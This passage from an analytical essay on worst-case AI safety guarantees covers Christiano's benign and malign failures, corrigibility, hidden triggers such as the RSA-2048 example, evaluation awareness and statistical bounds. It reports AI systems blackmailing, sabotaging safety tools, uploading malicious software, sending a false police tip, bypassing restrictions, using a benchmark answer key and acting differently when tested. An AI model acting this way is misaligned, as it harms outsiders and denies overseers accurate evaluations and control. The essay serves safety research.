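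The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, uses the same method in its work on getting AI models to answer honestly when they know the answer. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited people to suggest training strategies. It said that for every strategy ARC had considered, ARC could describe a case in which that strategy would fail, though such cases "may or may not come up in practice". ARC presents the process as a game in which a Builder proposes a strategy and a Breaker looks for a case that defeats it.

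Demski (2022), in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, explains how readers can mistake the Breaker's moves for predictions. Alignment researchers argue that training an AI system with rewards does not rule out "wireheading", in which the system takes control of its own reward signal, but readers might conclude that the researchers are confident this will happen. If a Builder proposed a plan that relied on wireheading, the Breaker would ask what happens when the system doesn't do it. Demski adds that the game also works with probabilities. The Builder can argue that a case is too unlikely to matter, though a Breaker who finds one unlikely case may be able to find many more.

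A more serious objection, from a commenter on Demski's essay, is that researchers who keep abandoning methods because of speculative dangers may end up studying strange, complicated proposals and neglecting simple ones that would have worked. In the commenter's example, developers reward an AI for approaching a diamond, and the Breaker worries that the AI will learn to pursue the reward itself. The commenter argued that experiments could help show when this happens, so it would be premature to abandon the method at the start. Demski answered that the Builder is free to make this argument. That is a fair defense of the rules, but a researcher can still give too much weight to a clever counterexample.

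Even when the estimated risk is low, safeguards need to work on more than typical inputs. If there is a 5 percent chance that a model is hostile, its safeguards matter most if it is hostile, because it will then be looking for the inputs and actions that defeat them. A lower estimate may justify spending less on the safeguards, but it does not make a hostile model any easier to contain. Christiano drew on this difference when the commenter Wei Dai asked why the troubled history of security proofs in cryptography had not made him more pessimistic. He replied that alignment seemed to be more about avoiding creating an adversary than about defending against one.

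### Preventing the worst outcomes

"Worst-case AI safety" has a third meaning, which concerns the severity of the outcome. In *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, Tobias Baumann uses the term for technical work to prevent s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. He wants to prevent advanced AI systems from creating large amounts of suffering as a means to some other goal, and to keep conflicts involving them from leading to terrible results. The second aim includes removing other parties' reasons to threaten an AI system and preventing the system from making or carrying out threats itself.

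This goal differs from alignment, because even an AI system under its users' control could cause such suffering. It overlaps with fail-safe design, which tries to limit the damage if alignment fails. Under Baumann's definition, a measure could succeed even if people lost control of an AI system, as long as vast suffering did not result. A measure that halved the chance of an s-risk would be valuable without meeting any worst-case standard, while a chatbot that never reveals a password on any input meets a worst-case standard unrelated to s-risks.

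It is less clear whether this work needs its own methods. Baumann thought it would be a striking coincidence if ordinary alignment research were also the best way to reduce s-risks. A commenter replied that a search engine uses the same algorithms for unrelated questions, so general methods for controlling AI might serve both purposes. A second commenter agreed that the coincidence was not obviously so striking, but doubted that the two kinds of work overlap completely. Another reply noted that in practice people would aim those methods at other goals. Baumann also thought that preventing a few specific outcomes might be easier than aligning AI with human values as a whole, but he conceded that this advantage could be small if the main difficulty is getting any reliable guarantee about how advanced AI will behave.

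## Which failures must never happen

A useful AI system can still make mistakes, so a workable worst-case standard has to exclude most of them. Christiano proposes judging ordinary quality on average and applying the worst-case standard only to a narrow class of failures. Under this proposal, the engineering assistant could produce a few poor designs but must never produce a forbidden one.

One of Christiano's critics wrote the combined goal as a single formula. If *c*(*x*, *a*) is the catastrophic harm that action *a* does in situation *x*, the developer tries to maximize

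$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,U(x, M(x))\,] \;-\; \max_{x \in S}\, c(x, M(x))$$

The maximum depends only on the worst description in *S*, so one disaster there costs as much as the same disaster on every description.

AI companies already make distinctions of this kind. In a 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic addressed only sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It left out sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and code that passes a particular test without doing the job. Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage was not significant, which is a much weaker claim than a worst-case guarantee.

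### Benign and malign failures

Christiano distinguishes benign failures from malign, or deliberate, ones. In a benign failure, the system performs badly because it meets a situation it doesn't know how to handle, as when the assistant has never seen a building on permafrost and proposes foundations that will sink. In a malign failure, the system remains competent but applies its intelligence to a goal that nobody intended, as when the assistant understands permafrost but adds a hidden remote control so that it can run the building itself.

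Some failures that look hostile count as benign. A hacker might trick the assistant into handing over confidential blueprints, but the intelligence behind the theft is the hacker's. Christiano compares such weaknesses to ordinary security holes, which create openings for harm without consistently working against human values. He thinks deliberate failures are less common, but they do consistently work against human values because they favor whatever the AI is pursuing.

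Benign failures can still be catastrophic. An AI that controls a nuclear plant could cause a meltdown by misreading an unusual sensor. Christiano accepts that incompetence can be disastrous when the stakes are high, but he doesn't think it necessary or possible to eliminate benign failures on every input. A guarantee against meltdowns therefore has to cover every cause, which makes it harder to give than a guarantee against malign failures alone.

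### What counts as acceptable

Christiano calls behavior that avoids the forbidden failures "acceptable". In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger quotes two conditions that Christiano set for a good definition of the term. First, people should be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and also earns a high average reward. Second, requiring a model to always behave acceptably should not make a hard problem much harder.

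These conditions tend to conflict. A definition that forbids only explosives is easy to satisfy, but an assistant could satisfy it and still plot to take over a power grid. Forbidding every design error would be sufficient, but nobody could build an assistant that meets that definition. Hubinger considers it acceptable for a model to make honest mistakes or do nothing interesting. He suggests that the definition might require a model to accept correction, to avoid deception, or to be myopic, which roughly means not pursuing long-term aims.

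Christiano hopes that avoiding catastrophe even in the worst case won't require a much larger network, but this depends on leaving a wide margin between acceptable and catastrophic behavior. He guesses that an image classifier needs a larger network to label every slightly altered photograph correctly than to label most of them correctly, because it has to learn a very intricate boundary. Avoiding catastrophe may not require such precision. An architect doesn't need to know exactly how much explosive would turn a building into a bomb, because ordinary buildings don't need any explosive.

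Yudkowsky doubted that training would produce the intended property. He thought Christiano reasoned as if training for a property yields it, when it may yield something that mostly fits but has strange exceptions. Christiano answered that he did not need a model to match people's intentions in every detail. But his hope still requires that a model with a wide margin exists and that training can find it. The image classifier suggests that the first requirement is easier to meet when the forbidden region is far from ordinary behavior, but it has little bearing on whether training can find such a model.

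The simplest way to train a model to behave acceptably is to penalize unacceptable behavior. Hubinger points out that this gives only an average-case guarantee, and only if deployment resembles training. A model could also learn to search for good plans while aiming at something other than its training score. If its planning skill carried over to new situations but its aim did not, it would competently pursue the wrong goal.

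### Why small errors can wait for correction

Average-case standards are good enough when mistakes are small and developers can correct them. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behavior over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than the time developers need to collect new data and retrain the system.

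The reasoning is short. Let *V*<sub>*t*</sub> be the expected value of the outcome if the actual system makes the first *t* decisions and an aligned system makes all the later ones. The total loss from using the actual system for *T* decisions is then a sum of the losses from each decision:

$$V_0 - V_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\,(V_{t-1} - V_t)$$

If no single decision can change the outcome by more than *ρ*, then *n* bad decisions can worsen it by at most *ρn*, and retraining keeps *n* low.

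Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 projects a day and no mistake costs more than $100. Customers start asking for a new kind of structure, and the assistant gets 5 percent of its projects wrong until the developers retrain it a week later. Its 350 mistakes that week cost at most $35,000. If this happened every month, the yearly cost would be at most $420,000, or about $1.15 per project.

If one of those mistakes destroys something worth $10 billion, the loss for that year averages about $27,000 per project, even though the error rate is the same and the retraining works just as well. Retraining may prevent another disaster, but it cannot reverse the loss.

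Christiano's formal target is a total loss, compared with an aligned system, of no more than roughly

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

Here *k* is the delay, in decisions, before retraining takes effect. The square root comes from online learning theory, the study of systems that keep learning as new data arrive. If *ρ* is $100 and *k* is 1, then ignoring a constant factor, the total loss is about $10,000 after 10,000 decisions and $100,000 after a million, so the average loss per decision falls from $1 to 10 cents. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for convex problems, where training cannot get stuck in a poor solution that only looks best nearby. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and Christiano relies on experiments and informal arguments to extend the idea to neural networks.

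An irreversible catastrophe makes *ρ* as large as everything at stake, which makes the bound useless. A deliberate failure can also increase *k*. If a model uses one decision to disable retraining, the delay never ends, and even small harms can add up without limit. Christiano's low-stakes setting therefore excludes AI systems that can quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

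### Whether harmful skill must appear in training

Christiano also concentrated on deliberate failures because developers may find them easier to detect. Training improves the parts of a network that affect its score. It doesn't improve a part that never does anything on the training examples, so there is no reason for that part to be intelligent. A deliberate failure takes intelligence, so it must rely on machinery that was active in training and that behaves differently under new conditions. Researchers could look for that machinery while the network processes ordinary training data, without imagining every possible input.

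Christiano illustrated this with aliens who train humans to solve math problems. The humans always do as they are told, so the aliens might conclude that the humans always will. If the aliens could read the humans' thoughts, they might learn that the humans obey only because they expect to die otherwise and would escape at the first chance. The thought of escape is present during training even though nobody escapes. A reader asked whether the argument assumes that AI skills don't carry over to new situations. Christiano said it doesn't, because it concerns only where the skills come from.

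Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic investigated why Claude had chosen blackmail. Anthropic believes the original source was internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. This fits Christiano's argument, since the pattern was in the model's training data.

IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a less comforting case. Anthropic trained an experimental model on real coding tasks, and it began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or told it to do so. The model had used its coding and reasoning skills throughout training, so the argument still holds. But a developer who checked only for behavior they had deliberately trained would have missed the danger.

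The same difficulty arose in one of four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. Its model Claude Mythos 5 was taking a hacking test and had been told it had no internet access, but an error had left the connection open. The model uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic found examples of similarly biased reasoning in the model's training records, but no definitive cause. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and later studies of the model's internal activity only weakly suggested that its statements differed from its internal state.

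Christiano's argument therefore explains fairly well where harmful skill comes from, but it is less useful for finding a failure in advance. A model uses its planning and coding skills on a great many training examples, so researchers still have to discover which conditions would turn those skills toward harm. Christiano thinks the model must in some sense be checking for those conditions during training, which would give researchers something to look for, but they would need much better tools to find it reliably.

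### Objections to a separate class

Avoiding catastrophe may be impossible to separate from the rest of an AI's work. The critic who wrote the combined formula gave the example of an AI that helps prevent nuclear war. Almost any part of its reasoning could contribute to a disaster, including its guess about what a foreign general will do. Christiano agreed that nobody can separate out the risk of catastrophe and said he had spoken carelessly, but he still wanted to rule out the failures he regards as failures of alignment. His concession is substantial because a worst-case standard limited to those failures would forbid the AI from plotting a war but would not stop it from giving disastrous advice in good faith.

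Developers might try to reduce the stakes by dividing a large task into small decisions and taking a vote on each. If five advisers each err independently 10 percent of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.9 percent of the time. But five copies of the same model may all make the same mistakes, in which case the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time. The critic thought the copies would usually share errors caused by a flaw in the AI's understanding.

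The value of a decision can also depend on other decisions. One wrong character can break a computer program, but a second does little more damage once the program is broken. Christiano would leave this to the overseer, the person or system that scores decisions, who could score each one by the difference it makes. This works only if the overseer can tell what that difference is.

Some harm does not come from any single action that a rule could forbid. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano described a world that would "gradually drift off the rails" as people handed more work to AI systems and understood less of what was happening. He compared humanity to a rich person whose subordinates accept instructions but never carry them out. By the time people wanted to take the work back, the AI systems might control the means of doing so. Every decision along the way could be low-stakes.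 Average-case training helps only if the scores reflect what people want, and in this scenario people cannot judge the decisions well enough to give such scores.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate arguments about reversible threats, irreversible threats and "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms across many pieces of work. A detector that examines one action at a time could easily miss diffuse sandbagging.

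Christiano himself raised a further problem. An honest mistake can turn into a deliberate failure. Suppose the assistant predicts what its user wants and then searches all possible plans for the one that best fits the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the search may settle on a plan that exploits the error, as in Garrabrant's example. The assistant is then using all the intelligence in its search against the user, even though the failure began as incompetence.

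### Accepting correction

In reply, Christiano proposes aiming for corrigible behavior instead of optimal behavior. A corrigible system accepts correction from the people responsible for it, including being shut down. If such an assistant misjudges what its user wants, the user rejects the plan and the assistant makes another. The failure becomes deliberate if the assistant tries to deceive the user or prevent the correction. This makes the line between mistakes and deliberate failures clearer, though Christiano called the idea highly speculative. It also does little about gradual harm, because people have to notice a problem before they can correct it.

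Even a modest version of the requirement may be hard to meet. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* considers an AI that fails to reliably avoid "pretty obviously unintended/dangerous actions", such as deploying a bioweapon. Avoiding these actions is in some ways a low bar, because it doesn't necessarily require a complete grasp of corrigibility. "Reliably" covers only the situations the AI will face, so an AI could meet this requirement and still fail a worst-case standard over all possible inputs.

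*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a more precise method. Many goals give an AI a reason to resist being changed, because a changed AI might get less of the reward it currently seeks. The method has the AI predict the reward it would get if it could block a change without giving anything up, then rewards it according to that prediction when it accepts the change. The AI then has nothing to gain by resisting. *Corrigibility Transformation* claims that this works for nearly any goal without reducing performance, as Christiano's cost condition requires. The experiments used two gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves around a grid, so they don't show whether large language models could learn such goals equally well.

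### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The incident is one of several in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The model was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, one of which had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website gave no description.

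This can reasonably be called benign, because the model was doing an odd task under incomplete instructions, and filling in a form is a natural example of something to do on a webpage. Nothing in the published account suggests that it wanted to mislead the police. But it competently invented a witness's memory, which is hard to call an honest mistake. The model behaved acceptably if that only requires accepting correction, but not if it also requires never deceiving anyone.

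Claude's false tip to police did little harm because a spam filter caught it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police found the tip marked as spam and confirmed that it had never reached them. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them, more than eleven weeks after the model sent it. If investigators had acted on the tip, they could have spent those weeks looking for the wrong person, and the correction would have come much too late to limit the harm.

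Other actions in the same report look more deliberate. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool. Anthropic calls most of this behavior "persistence", because the models worked around obstacles when they should have stopped. They apparently did so only to finish the tasks they had been given. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

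The label can also change as investigators learn more. In July, Anthropic described three of the hacking incidents as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that two forms of misalignment were involved, biased reasoning and recklessness. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that a model in any of the incidents had pursued a goal beyond its task or tried to evade oversight. These failures seem to fall between Christiano's two kinds, since the models were competent and did harm but were still trying to do the assigned job.

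If the worst-case standard covered every unauthorized action that affects outsiders, current models would fail it often under some conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns hacking tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute ran Mythos 5 with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. The model took unauthorized actions that affected outsiders in nine of 43 runs. Ordinary testing can find a failure that common without a worst-case method.

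The failure predicate is based only on the situation and the action, so it cannot capture whether a failure is deliberate, which depends on how the system arrived at the action. Developers can try to read the system's internal workings or forbid particular actions regardless of motive. A rule against sending false statements to the police would cover the Philadelphia tip, but an automated detector would have to recognize that the statement was false. A rule against submitting any form would be much easier to enforce, but it would also prevent Claude from booking a doctor's appointment.

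## Which situations the guarantee must cover

A rule against forbidden actions protects people only in the situations the guarantee covers. A worst case is the worst of some set of situations, written *S* in the formula for the worst-case standard. Two people who disagree about whether an AI system can meet that standard may have different sets in mind. The set could be as broad as every input the system can accept or as narrow as the situations the system believes are real.

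### Every possible input

For a language model, the largest set of situations a guarantee could cover is every text that fits into the model's input, including texts that nobody will ever write. A guarantee over this set covers every possible input, but if it forbids all serious harm, hardly any useful system could meet it.

The difficulty is false evidence. Suppose the engineering assistant controls a dam and receives forged survey reports, sensor readings and official letters. They say that the dam is about to burst and that only opening the gates at once will save the town below. In fact the dam is sound, and opening the gates will flood the town. A careful human engineer would also open the gates if the forgeries were good enough. The assistant could ask for confirmation, but the set also contains texts with forged confirmations. Genuine documents could read exactly the same, so no rule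 that turns texts into actions can be right in both cases. An assistant that never opens the gates would avoid flooding the town by mistake, but it would be useless when the dam really was about to burst.

Much cruder deception can work on current models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it cannot verify. In the discussion of Shlegeris's essay *worst case thinking in ai alignment*, one researcher expected that the techniques then available could not make language models fully robust against adversarial inputs.

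Covering the full set of situations is less hopeless if the guarantee defines failure more narrowly. For example, if it forbids only deliberate failures, an assistant that opens the gates in good faith has not violated it.

### Small changes to known inputs

Researchers who study image classifiers often choose a much smaller set. They take a photograph *x*<sub>0</sub> that the classifier labels correctly and include every image that differs from it by at most *ε* in each pixel value:

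$$S=\{x:\ |x_i-x_{0,i}|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every } i\}$$

This set is called a norm ball, because a norm is a way of measuring distance. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues showed a classifier a photograph that it labeled a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. After they made a change almost invisible to people, the classifier labeled the image a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

Their method works out how each pixel value affects the classifier's score and moves every value slightly in the harmful direction. This is so effective because the small changes add up. For example, if the score is a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values, with every weight equal to 0.01 or −0.01, moving each value by 0.007 in the harmful direction shifts the score by 10.5. Moving each value by the same amount in a random direction typically shifts the score by only about 0.03, because most of the changes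 cancel out. Testers who added random noise would therefore conclude that the classifier was stable.

A useful classifier can pass this test if *ε* is small, but the set leaves out inputs that aren't close to a known one, such as the same car upside down. The set also suits language poorly, because adding the single word "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can keep the meaning even if every word is different.

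An unrestricted adversarial example is any input that makes a model fail, however far it is from known inputs. In 2018, Song and colleagues produced such examples by generating images of a chosen kind of object and searching for ones that a classifier mislabeled. Unrestricted examples are more relevant to AI safety than slightly altered inputs, since neither attackers nor ordinary events are limited to tiny changes. They are also harder to judge, because a slightly altered picture of a panda still shows a panda, but someone has to decide the right answer for an entirely new situation.

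### Inputs that testers can build

Testers can try only the inputs they manage to construct. The Alignment Research Center points out that users may explore inputs the testers never considered, and that attackers may put more resources into the search. Christiano gave an example in which finding the *N*th failure takes 2<sup>*N*</sup> seconds. A day of searching would then uncover 16 failures and a thousand days only 26, so failures that the testers missed will eventually turn up after deployment.

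Christiano also described a failure that testers could not produce even if they knew exactly what to look for. He imagined a model that behaves well until it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Nobody has published these factors. The model can check a proposed pair almost instantly by multiplying the two numbers, but testers couldn't write an input that triggers the bad behavior unless they could factor RSA-2048. Guessing would be hopeless, because there are roughly 10<sup>305</sup> primes of the right length.

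The model would therefore practically never fail on any distribution the testers could sample. If somebody later factored the number and posted the result online, the deployed model could read it and misbehave. The chance of failure in deployment depends on progress in factoring, which the test results do not measure.

Hubinger states the general form in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. A deceptive model can make its bad behavior depend on a condition that is easier to recognize than to produce. If *α*(*x*) means that input *x* meets the condition, the model needs only

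$$\text{cost of checking } \alpha(x)\ \ll\ \text{cost of finding an } x \text{ that satisfies } \alpha$$

In a more ordinary example, a model trained on a lot of web text could wait to misbehave until it sees signs that the date is later than anything in its training data. Testers can type a future date into a prompt, but they can't supply the real news from that day.

With RSA-2048, testers who understood the model could at least prove that a bad input exists, because mathematicians know that the number is not prime. Hubinger notes that a model could instead use a condition that nobody knows can be met, such as receiving a text whose SHA-512 hash, a 512-bit fingerprint, is all zeros. Such a text very probably exists, but nobody has proved it.

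Christiano called his example silly, and it is not evidence that ordinary training produces such models, though someone could plant a trigger deliberately. It does show that a useful system can pass every test people can build and still be dangerous. Christiano therefore proposed letting testers describe situations they cannot construct. He calls such a description a pseudo-input.

### Situations that could arise in deployment

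The situations a system could actually encounter include seeing the factors of RSA-2048, if someone might publish them, but not elaborate forgeries that nobody will ever make. A useful system might meet a standard that covers only these situations, depending on who tries to deceive it. An assistant that only a company's own engineers can use will probably encounter fewer forged documents than one open to the public.

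Nobody can list these situations in advance, and "could arise" has no sharp boundary. Hubinger suggests multiplying the chance that a condition will hold in deployment by the chance that the model behaves unacceptably under that condition. If there is a 10 percent chance that the factors of RSA-2048 appear while Christiano's model is in use, the model has a 10 percent chance of misbehaving for that reason. This replaces the worst-case standard with a probabilistic one. Other standards consider the worst case over a set of possible distributions.

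Hubinger warned that a statistical guarantee from training would seem to carry over to deployment only if the model could not detect any difference between the two. He thought this would be especially hard to ensure if the model was looking for differences. Researchers have since measured how well models can find them.

### How often models recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models using 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. They showed each model a record and asked up to five questions about whether it came from a test. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

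Given a random test record and a random real record, a model that guesses will score the test record higher 50 percent of the time. The 12 models did so 76 to 89 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model outperformed the older ones. In 2025, Needham and colleagues reported up to 83 percent overall and 95 percent on tasks where the model acts as an agent, but they used different records and questions.

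These figures show what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, which assumes that the models answer honestly. The records of real use came from public sources and may not resemble any company's traffic. The scores also depended on which model wrote the conversation, and all the models tested for this effect judged conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use.

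Researchers can also check whether a model recognizes an evaluation without being asked, by examining either the reasoning it writes before it answers or its internal activity. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) give recent figures from both methods.

| Model and setting | Evidence | Share showing recognition | Reported by |
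|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tests for scheming | Written reasoning | Up to 33% | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, over the course of training | Written statements | Rose from 20% to 80% | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one alignment test | Written statements | About 9% | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5, tests by Apollo Research | Written reasoning | 27.7% | OpenAI |
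| GPT-6 Astra, tests by Apollo Research, same reasoning effort | Written reasoning | 41.1% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, tests by Apollo Research, maximum effort | Written reasoning | 50.6% | OpenAI |
| Claude, standard coding problems | Internal activity | About 26% | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| Claude, test of destructive coding | Internal activity | About 16% | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| Claude, real conversations | Internal activity | Under 1% | Vishwarupe and colleagues |

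Most of these rates come from different tests, so they do not show a trend. The two Astra rates and the GPT-5.5 rate are more comparable because Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measured all three.

A model's written statements can also miss many cases in which it recognizes a test. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic explained why it withheld the full results of tests that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit crimes such as blackmail. The model had often written that the scenarios looked like tests, and Anthropic expected that it recognized them even when it didn't say so.

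A model that recognizes a test can defeat it completely. In an incident Anthropic reported in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research, when it worked out which test it was taking, found the answer key and used it.

Evidence is mixed on whether a model's reasoning about being tested changes its behavior in safety tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that covert misbehavior became more common when they suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and less common when they added reasoning about being tested. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites other experiments in which adding or removing such statements had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

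A test score alone cannot settle how much this matters. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the difference between the rate of some behavior in test-like settings, *P*<sub>*T*</sub>, and its rate in settings like deployment, *P*<sub>*D*</sub>:

$$ED=P_T-P_D$$

One model might behave well in every test-like setting and badly in every deployment-like one. Another might behave well half the time in both. If an evaluation draws equally on the two kinds of setting and reports only the average, both models score 50 percent. Ordinary safety tests are even less informative, because they may sample only test-like settings. If a model schemes in 5 percent of test runs but 25 percent of deployment runs, a claim that its rate in deployment stays below 10 percent is false.

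A model that carries out an attack during a test has shown that it can, whether or not it recognized the test. Good behavior during a test is harder to interpret. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra so often recognized the tests and Apollo had only a few days to run them.

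Developers can make tests look more like deployment. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Astra write a new ending. A second model compared each new ending with the original and mistook the new one for the original 42.6 percent of the time; 50 percent would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Astra still wrote about being tested in 9.6 percent of these runs, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The gap was about as large in runs where neither model mentioned a test, which is decent evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol on such tasks. The result doesn't support the claim that Astra never misbehaves, because it did so at least occasionally in these runs.

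### Situations the system takes to be real

A guarantee could instead cover only the situations the system believes are real. A model that attacks a computer it correctly believes to be simulated harms nobody, and may behave differently when real people could suffer. A useful system could plausibly meet this guarantee, at least if it forbids only harm the system knowingly causes. If it also forbids harm caused unknowingly, forged evidence remains a problem, because a system fooled by a forgery believes the situation is real and the guarantee therefore covers it.

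The set leaves out harm a system does while wrongly believing that nothing is at stake. The PyPI incident would have fallen outside it, because Claude Mythos 5 kept insisting that it was in a simulation. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* argues that a model's unreasonable beliefs should count as failures of alignment. That would close the gap, but somebody would have to define how much contrary evidence makes a belief unreasonable.

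The UK's AI Security Institute faced a related difficulty when it tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated hacking tasks with apparent internet access. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and sometimes it correctly identified errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, these results are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But its stated belief that targets are fake is weak reassurance, as the PyPI incident shows.

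### Conversations, other agents and changed weights

A list of single inputs leaves out attackers who read each answer before writing the next message. A guarantee about long interactions therefore has to cover attackers' strategies as well as fixed texts. OpenAI tests for this by giving automated attackers *n* attempts and counting the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. A larger *n* covers more situations, so a model that passes with a few attempts may fail with more.

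The situation can also include other AI systems. OpenAI placed models in an environment with a message board where other agents had posted unauthorized instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52 percent of runs, while Astra never did. Hubinger raises the possibility that other AI systems could seek out the exact situations in which a model would turn deceptive. He adds that a model might be honest now but become deceptive once it has more time to think or learns more about its circumstances. Checking its present behavior would not rule this out.

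Finally, the guarantees considered so far apply to one fixed set of weights. Developers retrain their models, and customers may train them further for their own purposes. If *Θ* is the set of weights that the system might later have, a guarantee that survives those changes must satisfy

$$\text{for all } x\in S \text{ and all } \theta\in\Theta:\quad F(x,M_\theta(x))=0$$

If *Θ* contains every possible setting of the weights, no capable system can meet the guarantee, because some settings would turn the network into a harmful model. A workable guarantee has to limit which changes to the weights it covers, perhaps to a stated amount of further training on approved data. It would no longer apply if someone stole the weights and trained the model on other data.

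## Guarantees between the average and the worst case

Nobody can test every situation in a large set, so most guarantees for learned systems limit an average or a probability instead. The weakest limit the average loss. A loss is a number, usually from 0 to 1, that measures how bad an outcome is. Stronger guarantees limit the average loss over only the worst outcomes, or the average loss under every distribution in a stated family.

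### Setting a threshold from past cases

Suppose the engineering assistant has a filter that gives each proposal a risk score and withholds those above a cut-off. Conformal risk control is a method for choosing the cut-off. The developer collects *n* past cases with known outcomes, the calibration cases, and works out their average loss $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ at each level of caution *λ*. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the least cautious level that satisfies

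$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R_n(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

Here *α* is the target for the expected loss and *B* is the largest possible loss. The second term conservatively counts the next case as a loss of *B*. With 999 calibration cases, losses of 0 or 1 and a target of 1 percent, the filter may let a harmful proposal through in at most nine of them. The expected loss on the next case is then at most 1 percent.

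The proof requires the old cases and the new one to be exchangeable, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines to mean that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. The new case is then equally likely to be any of the 1,000. The proof also requires that more caution never increase the loss. A stricter filter can't let more harmful proposals through, but it can withhold an urgent flood warning. If the loss counts that harm too, the condition fails, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. Many losses have no cut-off to adjust, so *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adjusts the probabilities of the system's actions instead.

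The guarantee is also an average over random draws of the calibration sample. In one experiment, a model outlined polyps in medical images, and the target was to miss no more than 10 percent of each polyp on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits probably exceeded the target.

Small shifts in the mix of projects matter most when the target is strict. Suppose the filter meets a target of one failure in 10,000 projects, and then one project in 1,000 is of a new kind on which it always fails. The failure rate rises to about 11 in 10,000.

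### Bounds for a model chosen after seeing the data

A developer may want a bound that holds with a stated confidence, even for a model that training selected using the same data. Probably approximately correct (PAC) bounds provide this. "Probably" refers to the confidence, 1 − *δ*, and "approximately" to a margin of error. If training picks a model *h* from a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ using *n* independent examples, its true average loss *R*(*h*) and its average loss on those examples $\hat R(h)$ satisfy

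$$R(h)\le \hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The term ln |$\mathcal{H}$| accounts for choosing a model from many candidates. Any one model has a small chance of looking better than it is, and among a great many models, some almost certainly will. For large neural networks, the term is so large that researchers call the bound vacuous. Eight billion weights of 16 bits each allow 2 to the power of 128 billion different models, so with 300,000 examples the formula adds about 384 to a loss that cannot exceed 1.

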